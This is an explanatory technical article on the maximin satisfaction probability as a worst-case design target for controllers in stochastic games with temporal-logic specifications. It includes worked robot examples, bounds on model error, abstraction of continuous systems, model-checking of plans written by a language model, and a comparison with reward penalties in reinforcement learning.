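# The maximin satisfaction probability as a safety target for controllers in adversarial environments

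## Controllers, environments and temporal-logic specifications

The maximin satisfaction probability is the highest probability of success that a controller can guarantee, whatever its environment does. The controller succeeds if the machine's whole behaviour meets a formal specification, such as "reach the depot and never enter the hazard area". Engineers use this probability as a design target for robots, vehicles and other machines that have to work under disturbances or attacks. They look for the control strategy with the highest worst-case probability of success.

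The controller is the decision-maker being designed, and it chooses actions based on what it has observed. The environment is everything else that affects the outcome, such as other vehicles, people, the weather, or someone jamming the radio link. The environment is called an adversary when the designer models it as choosing whatever most lowers the probability of success. An adversary can represent an attacker or simply bad luck that the designer does not want to rely on avoiding.

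### States, actions and chance

The simplest model of a controller acting in its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a table of transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For a delivery robot, the state might record its position and whether its battery is low. The action "drive forward" might then move it to the next aisle with probability 0.95 and leave it where it was with probability 0.05. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

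A run is an infinite sequence of states, each reachable from the one before. Infinite runs suit controllers with no natural finishing time, such as those in lifts or power stations. A task that ends can also be modelled as an infinite run in which the robot stays in its last state for ever.

A strategy maps the history so far to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. A robot that must alternate between two rooms needs a small amount of memory, because its correct action in the corridor between them depends on which room it visited last.

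In an MDP, only the controller makes decisions, and the outcomes of its actions follow fixed probabilities. Niu and Clark (2019), in *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, argue that this is the wrong model for a system under attack. An intelligent attacker, unlike a gust of wind, can adapt to the controller and aim for the greatest damage. A jamming rate measured last year is a poor predictor of what an attacker will do after learning the robot's habits.

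In a stochastic game, the adversary also makes decisions. In a turn-based game, every state belongs either to the controller or to the adversary. The owner of the current state picks an action, and chance then draws the next state from the transition probabilities. An MDP is the special case in which the adversary owns no states. In concurrent games, both sides choose at the same time. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the turn-based game with a robot that maintains machines in a factory. The robot chooses between a safe path to the factory and a risky one, on which it gets permanently stuck with probability 0.5. Once the robot arrives, the environment, which is the adversary, decides whether to keep it there or send it away.

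### Three formulas

A specification in linear temporal logic (LTL) defines what counts as success. LTL can express requirements about order and repetition in time. Its formulas are built from labels, such as depot, hazard and charger, that are true or false in each state. For example, depot is true when the robot is at the depot. Formulas combine these labels using "and", "not" and two temporal operators. "Next $\varphi$" is true if $\varphi$ holds one step later. "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" is true if $\psi$ holds now or at some later step and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

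Two more operators follow from these. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $\Diamond\varphi$, is short for "true until $\varphi$". "Always $\varphi$", written $\Box\varphi$, means that "not $\varphi$" never comes about, or in symbols $\neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$. With them a designer can write down three common kinds of requirement:

- $\Box\neg\text{hazard}$: always avoid the hazard. One step into it, at any time, violates the formula.
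- $\Diamond\,\text{depot}$: eventually reach the depot. The formula sets no deadline, so a very late arrival still satisfies it.
- $\Box\Diamond\,\text{charger}$: visit the charger again and again. At every moment of the run a visit to the charger still lies ahead or is happening now, so the visits never stop.

The order of the operators matters. The formula $\Diamond\Box\,\text{charger}$ has the same symbols as the last formula in the list, but it is true only of runs in which the robot eventually parks at the charger and never leaves.

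The delivery robot's full task is the conjunction $\Box\neg\text{hazard}\wedge\Diamond\,\text{depot}$. The specification "not hazard until depot" sounds much the same in English, but it is also satisfied by a robot that delivers its parcel and then drives into the hazard. A designer who writes the task in LTL has to choose between the two.

Every complete run either satisfies a specification or violates it. Software can track which by translating the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the run state by state.

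### From a formula to a probability

Once the controller's strategy $\mu$ and the adversary's strategy $\nu$ are fixed, runs from a given state $s$ differ only by chance. The probability of a finite prefix of a run is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the side whose turn it is chooses the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. As Chatterjee and Henzinger explain in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, these prefix probabilities determine a unique probability measure on infinite runs. The satisfaction probability, usually written $\Pr_s^{\mu,\nu}(\varphi)$, is the probability under this measure that a run starting in $s$ satisfies the specification $\varphi$.

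A satisfaction probability belongs to a pair of strategies, and the designer controls only one of the two. The maximin objective deals with the other as follows:

$$v(s)\;=\;\sup_{\mu}\;\inf_{\nu}\;\Pr\nolimits_{s}^{\mu,\nu}(\varphi)$$

The definition of $v(s)$ is easiest to read from the right. The specification $\varphi$ separates success from failure, and $\Pr$ gives the probability of satisfying it under both strategies. The term $\inf_{\nu}$ takes the lowest such probability over all environment strategies, which is the satisfaction probability that a given controller strategy can guarantee. The term $\sup_{\mu}$ then takes the highest of these guarantees over all controller strategies. The result is the maximin satisfaction probability, or the value for short.

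The environment strategies in the formula can change over time, so an adversary may do nothing to the robot for a thousand steps and then attack. Because the $\inf$ is inside the $\sup$, the adversary's strategy can also depend on the controller's. Niu and Clark make this explicit by assuming that the adversary observes the control policy before choosing its attack. The adversary still cannot predict random events, so if the controller tosses a coin, the adversary knows only the odds.

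In the games considered here, the value is the same whichever side commits first. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) credits Martin (1998) and Maitra and Sudderth (1998) with the general result that, with finite action sets, $\sup\inf$ and $\inf\sup$ are equal for a very large class of objectives. This class includes every LTL formula. Each side commits to a complete rule for reacting to the other's moves, so the side that commits first can still respond to what the other does.

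Mathematicians write $\sup$ and $\inf$, the least upper and greatest lower bound, because some games have no best strategy. In certain concurrent games, the controller can get arbitrarily close to the value but never attain it. In finite turn-based games, both sides have optimal strategies that need only finite memory and no randomness, so one can write $\max$ and $\min$ instead. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does so and calls the result the "maximin probability". The first aim in the paper is a strategy under which every run satisfies the specification regardless of the environment. If no such strategy exists, the objective becomes the maximin probability.

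### A delivery robot with two routes

A small constructed example makes the calculation concrete. (The numbers do not come from any real robot.) A delivery robot must reach a depot and never enter a hazard, so its specification is $\Box\neg\text{hazard}\wedge\Diamond\,\text{depot}$. It can take route A or route B. The adversary sees which route the robot has taken and then decides whether to disturb it, say by blocking an aisle. After that, chance takes the robot either to the depot, where it stays, or into the hazard. The probabilities of success are these:

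| Route | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

One solves such a game from the last decision to the first. On route A, the robot's satisfaction probability is 0.99 if the adversary leaves it alone and 0.40 if the adversary disturbs it, so the adversary disturbs it. On route B, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, so the adversary again disturbs the robot, although it gains much less. The robot can therefore guarantee 0.40 on route A or 0.85 on route B, and it takes route B.

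The robot cannot do better by choosing its route at random. Suppose it takes route A with probability $p$ and route B otherwise. The adversary waits to see the route and disturbs whichever one the robot takes, so the robot succeeds with probability $0.40p + 0.85(1-p) = 0.85 - 0.45p$. This guarantee is highest when $p = 0$, so the robot's best strategy is always to take route B, and the value of the game is 0.85.

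If nothing disturbed the robot, the game would reduce to an MDP, and the best choice would be route A, which satisfies the specification with probability 0.99. Adding the adversary changes both the recommended route and the probability of satisfying the specification.

The two-route game ends after one move by each side, but the same definition covers games in which the adversary can interfere forever, where the values can be much lower. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot whose specification is $\Diamond\Box\,\text{charging}$, which means that from some point on it must always be charging. From the entrance, the action "go down", repeated as often as necessary, brings the robot to the charger with probability 1. But the adversary can push the robot into the workspace, where it cannot charge, every time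 it returns to the charger, so the satisfaction probability of this strategy is 0. The action "go up" also leads to the charging station, but with probability 0.1 the robot gets stuck there, where it charges forever and the adversary cannot reach it. "Go up" therefore guarantees a satisfaction probability of 0.1. No other strategy guarantees more, so the value of the game is 0.1.

### Where the objective came from

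The logical side of the subject dates back to 1957, when Alonzo Church asked whether one could automatically construct a circuit from a logical specification so that it behaves correctly for every possible sequence of inputs. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares one communication bus between two clients and has to answer each request without ever granting the bus to both at once. In 1969 Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem by treating it as a game in which the environment picks the inputs, the system picks the outputs, and the system wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the specification. This work grew into the field of reactive synthesis.

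The early algorithms were far too slow for practical use, largely because of the logic in which people wrote the specifications. Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977, according to the timeline in *Reactive Synthesis* (Piterman, 2022). Synthesis from LTL was still computationally demanding, but it came much closer to practical use. These games involved no randomness, so either the system had a strategy that always won or the environment had one that always defeated it. In the second case, the designer learned nothing about how often a good controller might succeed.

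Chance entered these models from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley defined stochastic games in 1953. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call his model the first general dynamic model of a game. For decades mathematicians studied such games for very general objectives, with little interest in algorithms. According to Chatterjee and Henzinger, computer scientists only later began to work out how to solve them for the objectives that synthesis needs, a class that contains everything LTL can express. In a stochastic game, one can ask for the best probability of winning even when no strategy wins for certain.

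Control engineers arrived at the same target because they doubted their own models. Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2012), in *Robust control of uncertain Markov Decision Processes with temporal logic specifications*, started from an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within a given set, a model called a robust MDP. Their method computes a control policy that maximises the worst-case probability of satisfying a temporal-logic specification over all the probabilities in the set. The adversary in this problem represents the designer's ignorance, not an attacker. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, nevertheless describe robust MDPs as a game between an agent that picks actions and an adversarial "nature" that picks the probabilities, and they note that a robust MDP can be formally converted into a stochastic game.

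## What the worst-case probability guarantees

Suppose a designer has solved the game and built a controller whose strategy $\mu^*$ attains the value $v$. By the definition of the value, the following then holds for every environment strategy $\nu$ in the model:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{s}^{\mu^*,\nu}(\varphi)\;\ge\;v$$

A delivery robot that takes route B therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.85, whether the adversary blocks the aisle every day, never, or only when it rains. The designer does not need to estimate how likely each of these strategies is. If the adversary picks its strategy at random, the robot's overall probability of success is an average of probabilities that are all at least 0.85, so it is also at least 0.85.

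The calculation assumes a hostile, well-informed adversary, but the real environment need not be hostile or well informed. In *Automata-Based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems*, Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) design controllers for systems with a hostile input and note that their guarantee holds however the opponent picks that input, rationally or not. The probability of success can only rise if the environment plays badly.

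With a guarantee of 0.85, any single delivery may still fail. But over a long series of deliveries that all start from the same state, the robot will complete at least about 85% of them. This holds even if the adversary changes tactics between deliveries, because each delivery succeeds with probability at least 0.85 regardless of what happened in earlier ones.

Every controller has its own guarantee, including one written by hand. For example, a robot that always takes route A has a guarantee of 0.40.

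### Why a probability and not a verdict

Once chance enters, the yes/no question of reactive synthesis, whether the system can always win, splits into several. Asadi, Brice and Henzinger (2026), in *Beyond Optimality*, set out three, each weaker than the one before:

- Sure: does some strategy satisfy the specification on every run, against every opponent?
- Almost sure: does some strategy satisfy it with probability 1 against every opponent?
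- Limit-sure: for every $\varepsilon>0$, does some strategy satisfy it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ against every opponent?

If a door opens with probability 0.5 at each push, a robot that keeps pushing will almost surely get through. A run in which the door never opens is possible, but it has probability 0.

In the two-route warehouse, the answer to all three questions is no, because a disturbed robot may end up in the hazard on either route. A weaker question is whether the robot can guarantee some positive probability of success, and both routes pass that test. None of these questions distinguishes a guarantee of 0.40 from one of 0.85. In *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) say they compute exact values because yes/no analysis does not distinguish among policies when no almost-sure guarantee exists. No such guarantee exists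 for any machine with a part that can fail at random, however rarely, if the failure violates the specification.

In a finite turn-based game, the answer to the yes/no almost-sure question depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. An engineer who knows that a wheel can slip, but not how often, can still answer it. The maximin probability does depend on the slip rate, so errors in the measured rate carry over into the guarantee.

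### When some strategy attains the value

In every game $\sup\inf\le\inf\sup$, because a side does at least as well when it knows the other's strategy before choosing its own. In the games considered here, the two are equal. When their common value is 0.85, some controller guarantees a satisfaction probability of 0.85 or arbitrarily close to it, and some adversary strategy limits every controller to 0.85 or arbitrarily close to it. If a customer asks for a guarantee of 0.90, no controller can provide it, so the designer needs a better machine, a safer building or a weaker specification.

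In *Perfect-information Stochastic Parity Games*, Zielonka proved a stronger result than equality for finite turn-based games whose specification is given as a parity automaton. Such an automaton gives each of its states a number, called a colour, and accepts a run if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is odd (some authors, including Zielonka, use even). Every LTL formula can be translated into a parity automaton. Running the game in step with the automaton produces the product game, in which each state also records progress on the specification. In the product game, both sides have optimal strategies that are pure, meaning that they never randomise, and memoryless.

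For the delivery robot, the automaton needs three states: still delivering, delivered, and failed. An optimal controller is then a finite table with one action for each combination of the robot's situation and the automaton's state. Once the table is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, so it also has a best reply that is a table. A more elaborate plan, such as waiting a thousand steps before attacking, cannot push the satisfaction probability any lower than that reply does.

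Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues extend the result to robust MDPs whose uncertainty sets are described by linear inequalities, assuming that the adversary can choose from each set independently. Each set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and the adversary can do just as well by choosing only corners, so the problem becomes a finite turn-based game again.

A memoryless controller can fail when it has infinitely many actions. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller with no opponent, a single working state and infinitely many actions, numbered from 0, where action $i$ causes a crash with probability $2^{-(i+1)}$. A controller that starts from action $k$ and keeps moving to safer actions crashes with total probability at most $2^{-k}$, so the value is 1. But a memoryless controller runs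 the same risk at every step, so over an infinite run it crashes with probability 1. A finite table of actions cannot prevent this.

When both sides move simultaneously, the value still exists, but the controller may be unable to attain it. Martin, in *The determinacy of Blackwell games* (1998), proved that the value exists using a theorem about games with alternating moves and no randomness. Maitra and Sudderth, in *Stochastic Games with Borel Payoffs*, explain how the argument works for stochastic games. For a candidate value $v$, player 1 assigns a promised payoff to every possible outcome of the first round. These promises must be large enough that, if they came true, player 1 could secure at least $v$ from that round. Player 2 then picks an outcome, and player 1 must assign promises for the next round that are large enough to secure the payoff promised for that outcome. This continues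 forever, and player 1 wins if the actual payoff is at least the lower limit of the promises. One player always has a winning strategy in this auxiliary game. It is player 1 for every $v$ below a certain threshold and player 2 for every $v$ above it. That threshold is the value of the original game, though Maitra and Sudderth note that the proof does not show how to find it.

The standard example of a value out of reach is the snowball game, also called hide-or-run. One player hides and wants to get home, and the other has a single snowball. In each round the first player hides or runs while the second waits or throws. Running into a throw loses. Running while the other waits wins, and so does hiding from a throw, since the snowball is then gone. If one hides and the other waits, they play another round. Kiefer and colleagues work out what happens if the runner runs with probability $\varepsilon$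 in each round and the thrower throws with probability $x$. The runner gets home with probability

$$1-\frac{x\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+x(1-\varepsilon)}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon .$$

The runner can therefore guarantee 0.999 by taking $\varepsilon=0.001$, and the value is 1. But no strategy guarantees 1, because a runner who never runs may wait forever, and one who runs with positive probability in some round may be hit in that round. The runner thus wins limit-surely but not almost surely. Getting closer to the value also takes longer. Against a thrower who only waits, a runner with $\varepsilon=0.001$ needs 1,000 rounds on average.

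Whether this can happen depends on the specification. Kiefer and colleagues prove that a player who only has to avoid something, and who has finitely many actions in each state, always has an optimal memoryless strategy, even with simultaneous moves. The problem therefore can't arise for "never enter the hazard", but it can for "eventually reach the depot".

In the snowball game, the thrower wants to keep the runner from getting home. The runner can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the thrower's value is 0. Yet Asadi, Brice and Henzinger find a strategy that gives the thrower a positive chance against every runner. The thrower secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to never throw or to throw with probability 0.5 in each round. A runner who hides forever then fails half the time, and one who hides for ten rounds and then runs is hit with probability 1/4,096, which is small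 but positive. Asadi, Brice and Henzinger call such strategies hyperoptimal because they secure strictly more than the value against each opponent, although opponents can hold them as close to the value as they like. A designer who looked only at the value would rate this strategy no better than one with no chance of stopping the runner.

### Combining two guarantees

Engineers often check requirements one at a time. Suppose one controller guarantees a probability of 0.99 for "never enter the hazard" and 0.99 for "reach the depot". In any modelled environment, it violates each requirement with probability at most 0.01. The probability of violating at least one is at most the sum, 0.02, so the controller satisfies both with probability at least 0.98. This is the union bound. For guarantees $p_1,\dots,p_n$ it gives

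$$\Pr(\varphi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_n)\;\ge\;1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The argument does not assume that the failures are independent, which matters because an adversary may be able to link them. If no run both hits the hazard and misses the depot, the controller achieves exactly 0.98. If every run that does one also does the other, it achieves 0.99.

The union bound applies only if the same controller gives all the guarantees. A robot at a fork may be able to guarantee "always stay in the left wing" by turning left or "always stay in the right wing" by turning right, but it cannot guarantee both. The bound also weakens as requirements accumulate, and it falls to zero for a hundred requirements at 0.99 each. In that case the designer can combine all the requirements into one formula and compute its value directly. The result is never below the union bound and may be well above it.

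### What happens when the model is wrong

The guarantee covers only the environments in the model. If the modelled adversary can block aisles but a real attacker also falsifies the robot's position readings, the 0.85 guarantee does not apply. The guarantee also covers only the specification the designer wrote, so a high probability of satisfying "not hazard until depot" does not ensure that the robot avoids hazards after it reaches the depot.

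Numerical errors in the transition probabilities are easier to handle. The total-variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose that in every state, for every pair of actions, the true distribution of the next state is within total-variation distance $d$ of the modelled one. Suppose also that the specification has a deadline, so the first $H$ steps determine whether a run satisfies it.

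Fix both sides' strategies, and let $p_i$ be the satisfaction probability in a mixed process that follows the true probabilities for the first $i$ steps and the modelled ones after that. Then $p_0$ is the probability in the model and $p_H$ is the real one. The processes behind $p_i$ and $p_{i+1}$ differ in a single draw, the one at step $i+1$. After that draw, the chance of eventual success is some number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the history so far, and the two processes share it. Changing the distribution of the draw by at most $d$ changes the average of that number by at most $d$. Adding up the steps gives

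$$|p_H-p_0|\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}|p_{i+1}-p_i|\;\le\;Hd .$$

*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014) uses the same step-by-step exchange to compare one policy in two models. Because the bound holds for every pair of strategies, it also holds for the worst case. With an error of $d=0.001$ and a deadline of $H=100$ steps, a guarantee of 0.85 becomes a guarantee of at least 0.75. If the deadline is 850 steps, the lower bound falls to 0.

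The bound is not overly pessimistic. If the robot never slips into the hazard in the model, but in reality does so with probability 0.001 at each step, the model gives a probability of 1 for avoiding the hazard. The true probability is about 0.90 over 100 steps, 0.37 over 1,000 steps, and 0 over an infinite run.

For specifications without a deadline, a small error per step therefore gives no bound in general. *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (2016) gives an extreme example with two processes that each produce an endless random sequence of two symbols. One produces each symbol with probability 0.5, and the other favours one of them by some $\varepsilon>0$. However small $\varepsilon$ is, the total-variation distance between their distributions over infinite sequences is 1, the largest possible, because the long-run frequencies of the symbols identify the process.

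Model errors matter less for tasks that end. If the modelled robot finishes, successfully or not, after 40 steps on average whatever the adversary does, the loss is at most $40d$ even without a deadline, because errors matter only until the robot finishes. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (Haesaert and Soudjani, 2018) takes a related approach to co-safe formulas, which a run can satisfy in a finite number of steps, such as "eventually reach the depot". It builds the error into each step of the calculation instead of subtracting it at the end, and proves that the calculation converges to a valid lower bound for tasks with no time limit.

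### Continuous systems

A robot's position, speed and temperature vary continuously, so a model of it has infinitely many states. Engineers usually handle this by abstraction, which means dividing the state space into finitely many regions and treating each region as one state. This introduces an error, because two points in the same region can behave differently. One can let the adversary choose among these behaviors instead of estimating the error and subtracting it.

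*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) analyses this method for finite-horizon specifications. For each region and action, the abstraction contains a set of possible distributions over the next region. The abstraction is sound if, for every point in the region, the set includes the distribution the real system would produce from there. The adversary picks a distribution from this set. Since the real one is always among its options, the abstraction's maximin satisfaction probability is a lower bound for the real system under the resulting controller. If the environment's choices instead help the controller, the resulting probability is an upper bound.

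If the bounds are far apart, smaller regions may bring them closer together, depending on how the model describes the possible transition probabilities. Interval MDPs give a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each next region separately. Suppose that a gust comes from the left or the right, each with probability 0.5. A gust from the left takes the robot into region 1 or 2, and a gust from the right takes it into region 8 or 9. Each of the four regions then gets the interval from 0 to 0.5. These intervals allow the adversary to put probability 0.5 on region 1 and 0.5 on region 2, as if the wind never blew from the right. Set-valued MDPs rule this out by requiring a total probability of 0.5 for regions 1 and 2 and 0.5 for regions 8 and 9.

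Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, with their construction, the bounds from set-valued abstractions converge to the true optimal probability as the regions shrink. They also give a counterexample for a common way of building interval abstractions, in which the bounds stay at 0 and 1 however small the regions are. They tested both kinds of abstraction on a heating system that had to reach a target band around 21 degrees within 20 steps without leaving the range from 19 to 22. After eight rounds of refinement, the set-valued bounds were within 2% of each other, while the interval bounds had not improved. A low guaranteed probability can therefore come from the abstraction rather than a weakness in the controller, and the upper bound helps distinguish the two cases.

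The adversary in that work represents only abstraction error. Zhong and colleagues add a real opponent to a continuous system and track the abstraction error separately, with one tolerance for the difference in outputs and another for the mismatch in probabilities at each step. They apply the method to a quadrotor, again over a finite horizon.

### Checking plans written by language models

The guarantee does not depend on how the controller was made, so engineers can check controllers they have no other reason to trust. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026), language models write controllers as short lists of rules. A typical rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal without hitting a wall or risking a slip into the path of a moving obstacle. Before each run, a probabilistic model checker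 computes the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement, and the system uses the rule list only if every probability meets its threshold.

In the main test, a robot had to visit three goals in order on a grid, where each move went sideways by accident with probability 0.3. The minimum probabilities were 0.8 for reaching each goal and for keeping to the order, and 0.7 for avoiding the obstacle on each leg. The environment involved chance but no adversary, so the worst case covered only the choices that the rule list left open. In one example, the checker found a worst-case probability of 0.793 for reaching the second goal before the third. This was below the 0.8 threshold, so the system rejected the list and had the language model write another, which reached 0.822.

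Rule lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on about 90% of grids that were not used to write them, many of which were larger than any the model had seen. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning passed on 77% of random grids and 60% of patterned grids. No controller of either kind passed in long games of Pac-Man, where the threshold was hard to meet. In games of length 50, a controller passed only if its probability of being caught was within 0.009 of the lowest achievable.

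Even if every goal and leg meets its threshold, the union bound gives no positive lower bound on the probability that a single run meets all the requirements. The thresholds allow a failure probability of 0.2 for each of the three goals and 0.3 for each of the three legs, which adds up to 1.5 across all six. Arya and colleagues also state that their guarantees hold only for their models, which they assume to be exact. The list that scored 0.822 cleared its threshold by 0.022, and a model error of 0.001 per step could use up that margin in 22 steps.

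## Meeting a specification versus accumulating reward

Most automated controllers aim for a high expected return, which is the average, over chance, of the sum of the rewards in a run. This target differs from the maximin satisfaction probability in what it scores and in how it treats environments. Either can change without the other, which gives four possible targets:

| Score | Average over environments | Worst environment |
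|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | Expected return | Worst-case expected return |
| Specification satisfied or violated | Average satisfaction probability | Maximin satisfaction probability |

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from rewards by trial and error, normally to maximise the expected return. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) covers the worst-case version and defines four ways to score a run: the total reward up to a deadline, the total reward over the whole run, a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less, and the long-run average reward per step.

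If there is only one possible environment, the average and the worst case are equal, so the designer only has to choose between a sum of rewards and a specification.

### One payoff for the whole run

A satisfaction probability is itself an expected value. Suppose a run earns a payoff of 1 if it satisfies the specification $\varphi$ and 0 if it does not. The average payoff is then the probability of earning a 1:

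$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\text{run satisfies }\varphi]\big]=\Pr(\varphi).$$

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) proves this for runs of limited length, using an automaton that reads the run and determines the payoff at the last step. Both targets therefore average over random outcomes. But a specification gives every successful run the same score, while a sum of rewards can make one successful run worth several others.

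Discounting can break the equality. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If every run lasts exactly $H$ steps, discounting shrinks every final payoff by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of controllers. But if runs stop as soon as the outcome is clear, a quick success is worth more than a slow one. With $\gamma=0.99$, a plan that succeeds with probability 0.99 after 100 steps scores about 0.36, while a plan that succeeds with probability 0.90 after 10 steps scores about 0.81.

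Adalat and colleagues show that the discounted score is within $\xi$ of the true probability if $\gamma\ge(1-\xi)^{1/H}$, where $H$ is now the longest possible run. For an error of at most 0.01 over 100 steps, $\gamma$ has to be at least about 0.9999. In tasks that are certain to end, the designer can also set $\gamma=1$.

### The price of a violation

Suppose a delivery robot has two plans. The careful plan satisfies the specification with probability 0.99 and earns a reward of 10 if it succeeds. The hasty plan succeeds with probability 0.90 and earns 12, perhaps because the customer pays extra for speed. If either plan fails, the robot ends up in the hazard and earns nothing.

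The careful plan has the higher satisfaction probability, but its expected reward is only 9.9, compared with 10.8 for the hasty plan. The designer can try to correct this by charging a penalty $c$ for each violation. The expected rewards are then

$$\text{careful: } 9.9-0.01c,\qquad \text{hasty: } 10.8-0.10c .$$

The careful plan has the higher expected reward only if $0.09c>0.9$, so the penalty must exceed 10. If the hasty plan instead earns 30 on success, its expected reward becomes $27-0.10c$, and the penalty must exceed 190. The hasty plan is as dangerous as before, but a robot with a penalty of 20 would now choose it.

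In general, if the careful plan succeeds with probability $p_1$ and earns $r_1$, and the hasty plan succeeds with a lower probability $p_2$ and earns $r_2$, the penalty must satisfy

$$c>\frac{p_2r_2-p_1r_1}{p_1-p_2}.$$

The numerator is the extra expected reward from the hasty plan, and the denominator is the satisfaction probability it gives up. The required penalty therefore also rises as the two plans' satisfaction probabilities get closer. If the hasty plan succeeds with probability 0.98 and earns a reward of 12, the penalty must exceed 186.

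Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty of the same form for tasks with many steps. The penalty is the range of the ordinary rewards times the longest expected time to finish, divided by a measure of how much the controller's choices affect the probability of failure. Computing it exactly requires knowledge of every possible controller, so their algorithm estimates it during learning.

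Discounting raises the price further when a crash comes long after the mistake that made it unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) models failure as a state that the system never leaves and that costs $C$ at every step. Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and that the system has no randomness. A controller that makes the fatal mistake may still collect 1 per step for $H$ steps, while a safe one may collect nothing. The penalty is certain to deter the mistake only if

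$$C>\frac{1}{\gamma^H}-1 .$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this is about 1.7 for a delay of 100 steps and about 151 for a delay of 500.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that in deterministic systems, under mild conditions, some finite penalty for failure makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever it is avoidable. Any larger penalty also works. However, the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and a very large one can hamper exploration or cause numerical problems. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties slowed learning in a gridworld with a lava pit.

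Another difficulty is that even the careful plan sometimes incurs the penalty by chance. A robot that never leaves its charger earns 0 and stays out of the hazard. If the penalty $c$ applies only to entering the hazard, the careful plan beats staying put only when $9.9-0.01c>0$, so the penalty must be below 990. If the hasty plan earns 120, the careful plan beats it only when the penalty is above 1,090, so no penalty makes the careful plan the best of the three.

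The specification $\Box\neg\text{hazard}\wedge\Diamond\,\text{depot}$ avoids this problem because a robot that never leaves has a satisfaction probability of 0. A reward designer could also penalize a failure to deliver, but without a deadline there is no step at which the delivery has definitely failed.

### Penalties in published driving research

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did a similar calculation for reward functions from research on self-driving cars. They compared a trip that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. In seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate, the crash scored higher than staying parked.

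Knox and colleagues then asked how reliable a driver had to be before driving scored as well as staying parked. In the delivery example, with a payment of 10 and a penalty of 10, setting out beats staying at the charger whenever the probability of success exceeds 0.5. With a penalty of 190, it must exceed 0.95. They converted such thresholds into kilometres per collision and compared them with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving could beat staying parked with about 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would have over the same distance. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

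A heavier penalty can hinder training, since a car that drives badly may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Researchers seem to have chosen their rewards less systematically than this. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned behaviour looked satisfactory.

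### Why rewards need memory

A standard reward function is Markov, so the reward at each step depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. This makes it awkward to express tasks that depend on history. Suppose a robot must patrol two rooms and its state records only its position. If it is rewarded for being in either room, it earns just as much by staying in one of them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also gives patrolling while avoiding obstacles as an example of an objective that is hard to write as a reward.

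*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express some tasks. One example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, but may use any of the four. Its state is its position, so no Markov reward can make the four acceptable controllers better than all the others.

A smaller example from the same paper shows why. There are two states and two actions, $a$ and $b$, and the controller must use each action in exactly one state. It can choose $a$ in the first state and $b$ in the second, or the reverse. If both of these controllers have the highest possible return, then both actions are optimal in each state. A controller that chooses $a$ in both states therefore also has the highest return, although it fails the task.

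Such tasks are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable controllers for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that determines whether a matching reward exists and, if so, finds one.

More memory often solves the problem. If the grid robot's state includes the direction of its first move, a penalty for moving in any other direction expresses the task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that later work by Abel and others resolved one of the original counterexamples by constructing a richer state.

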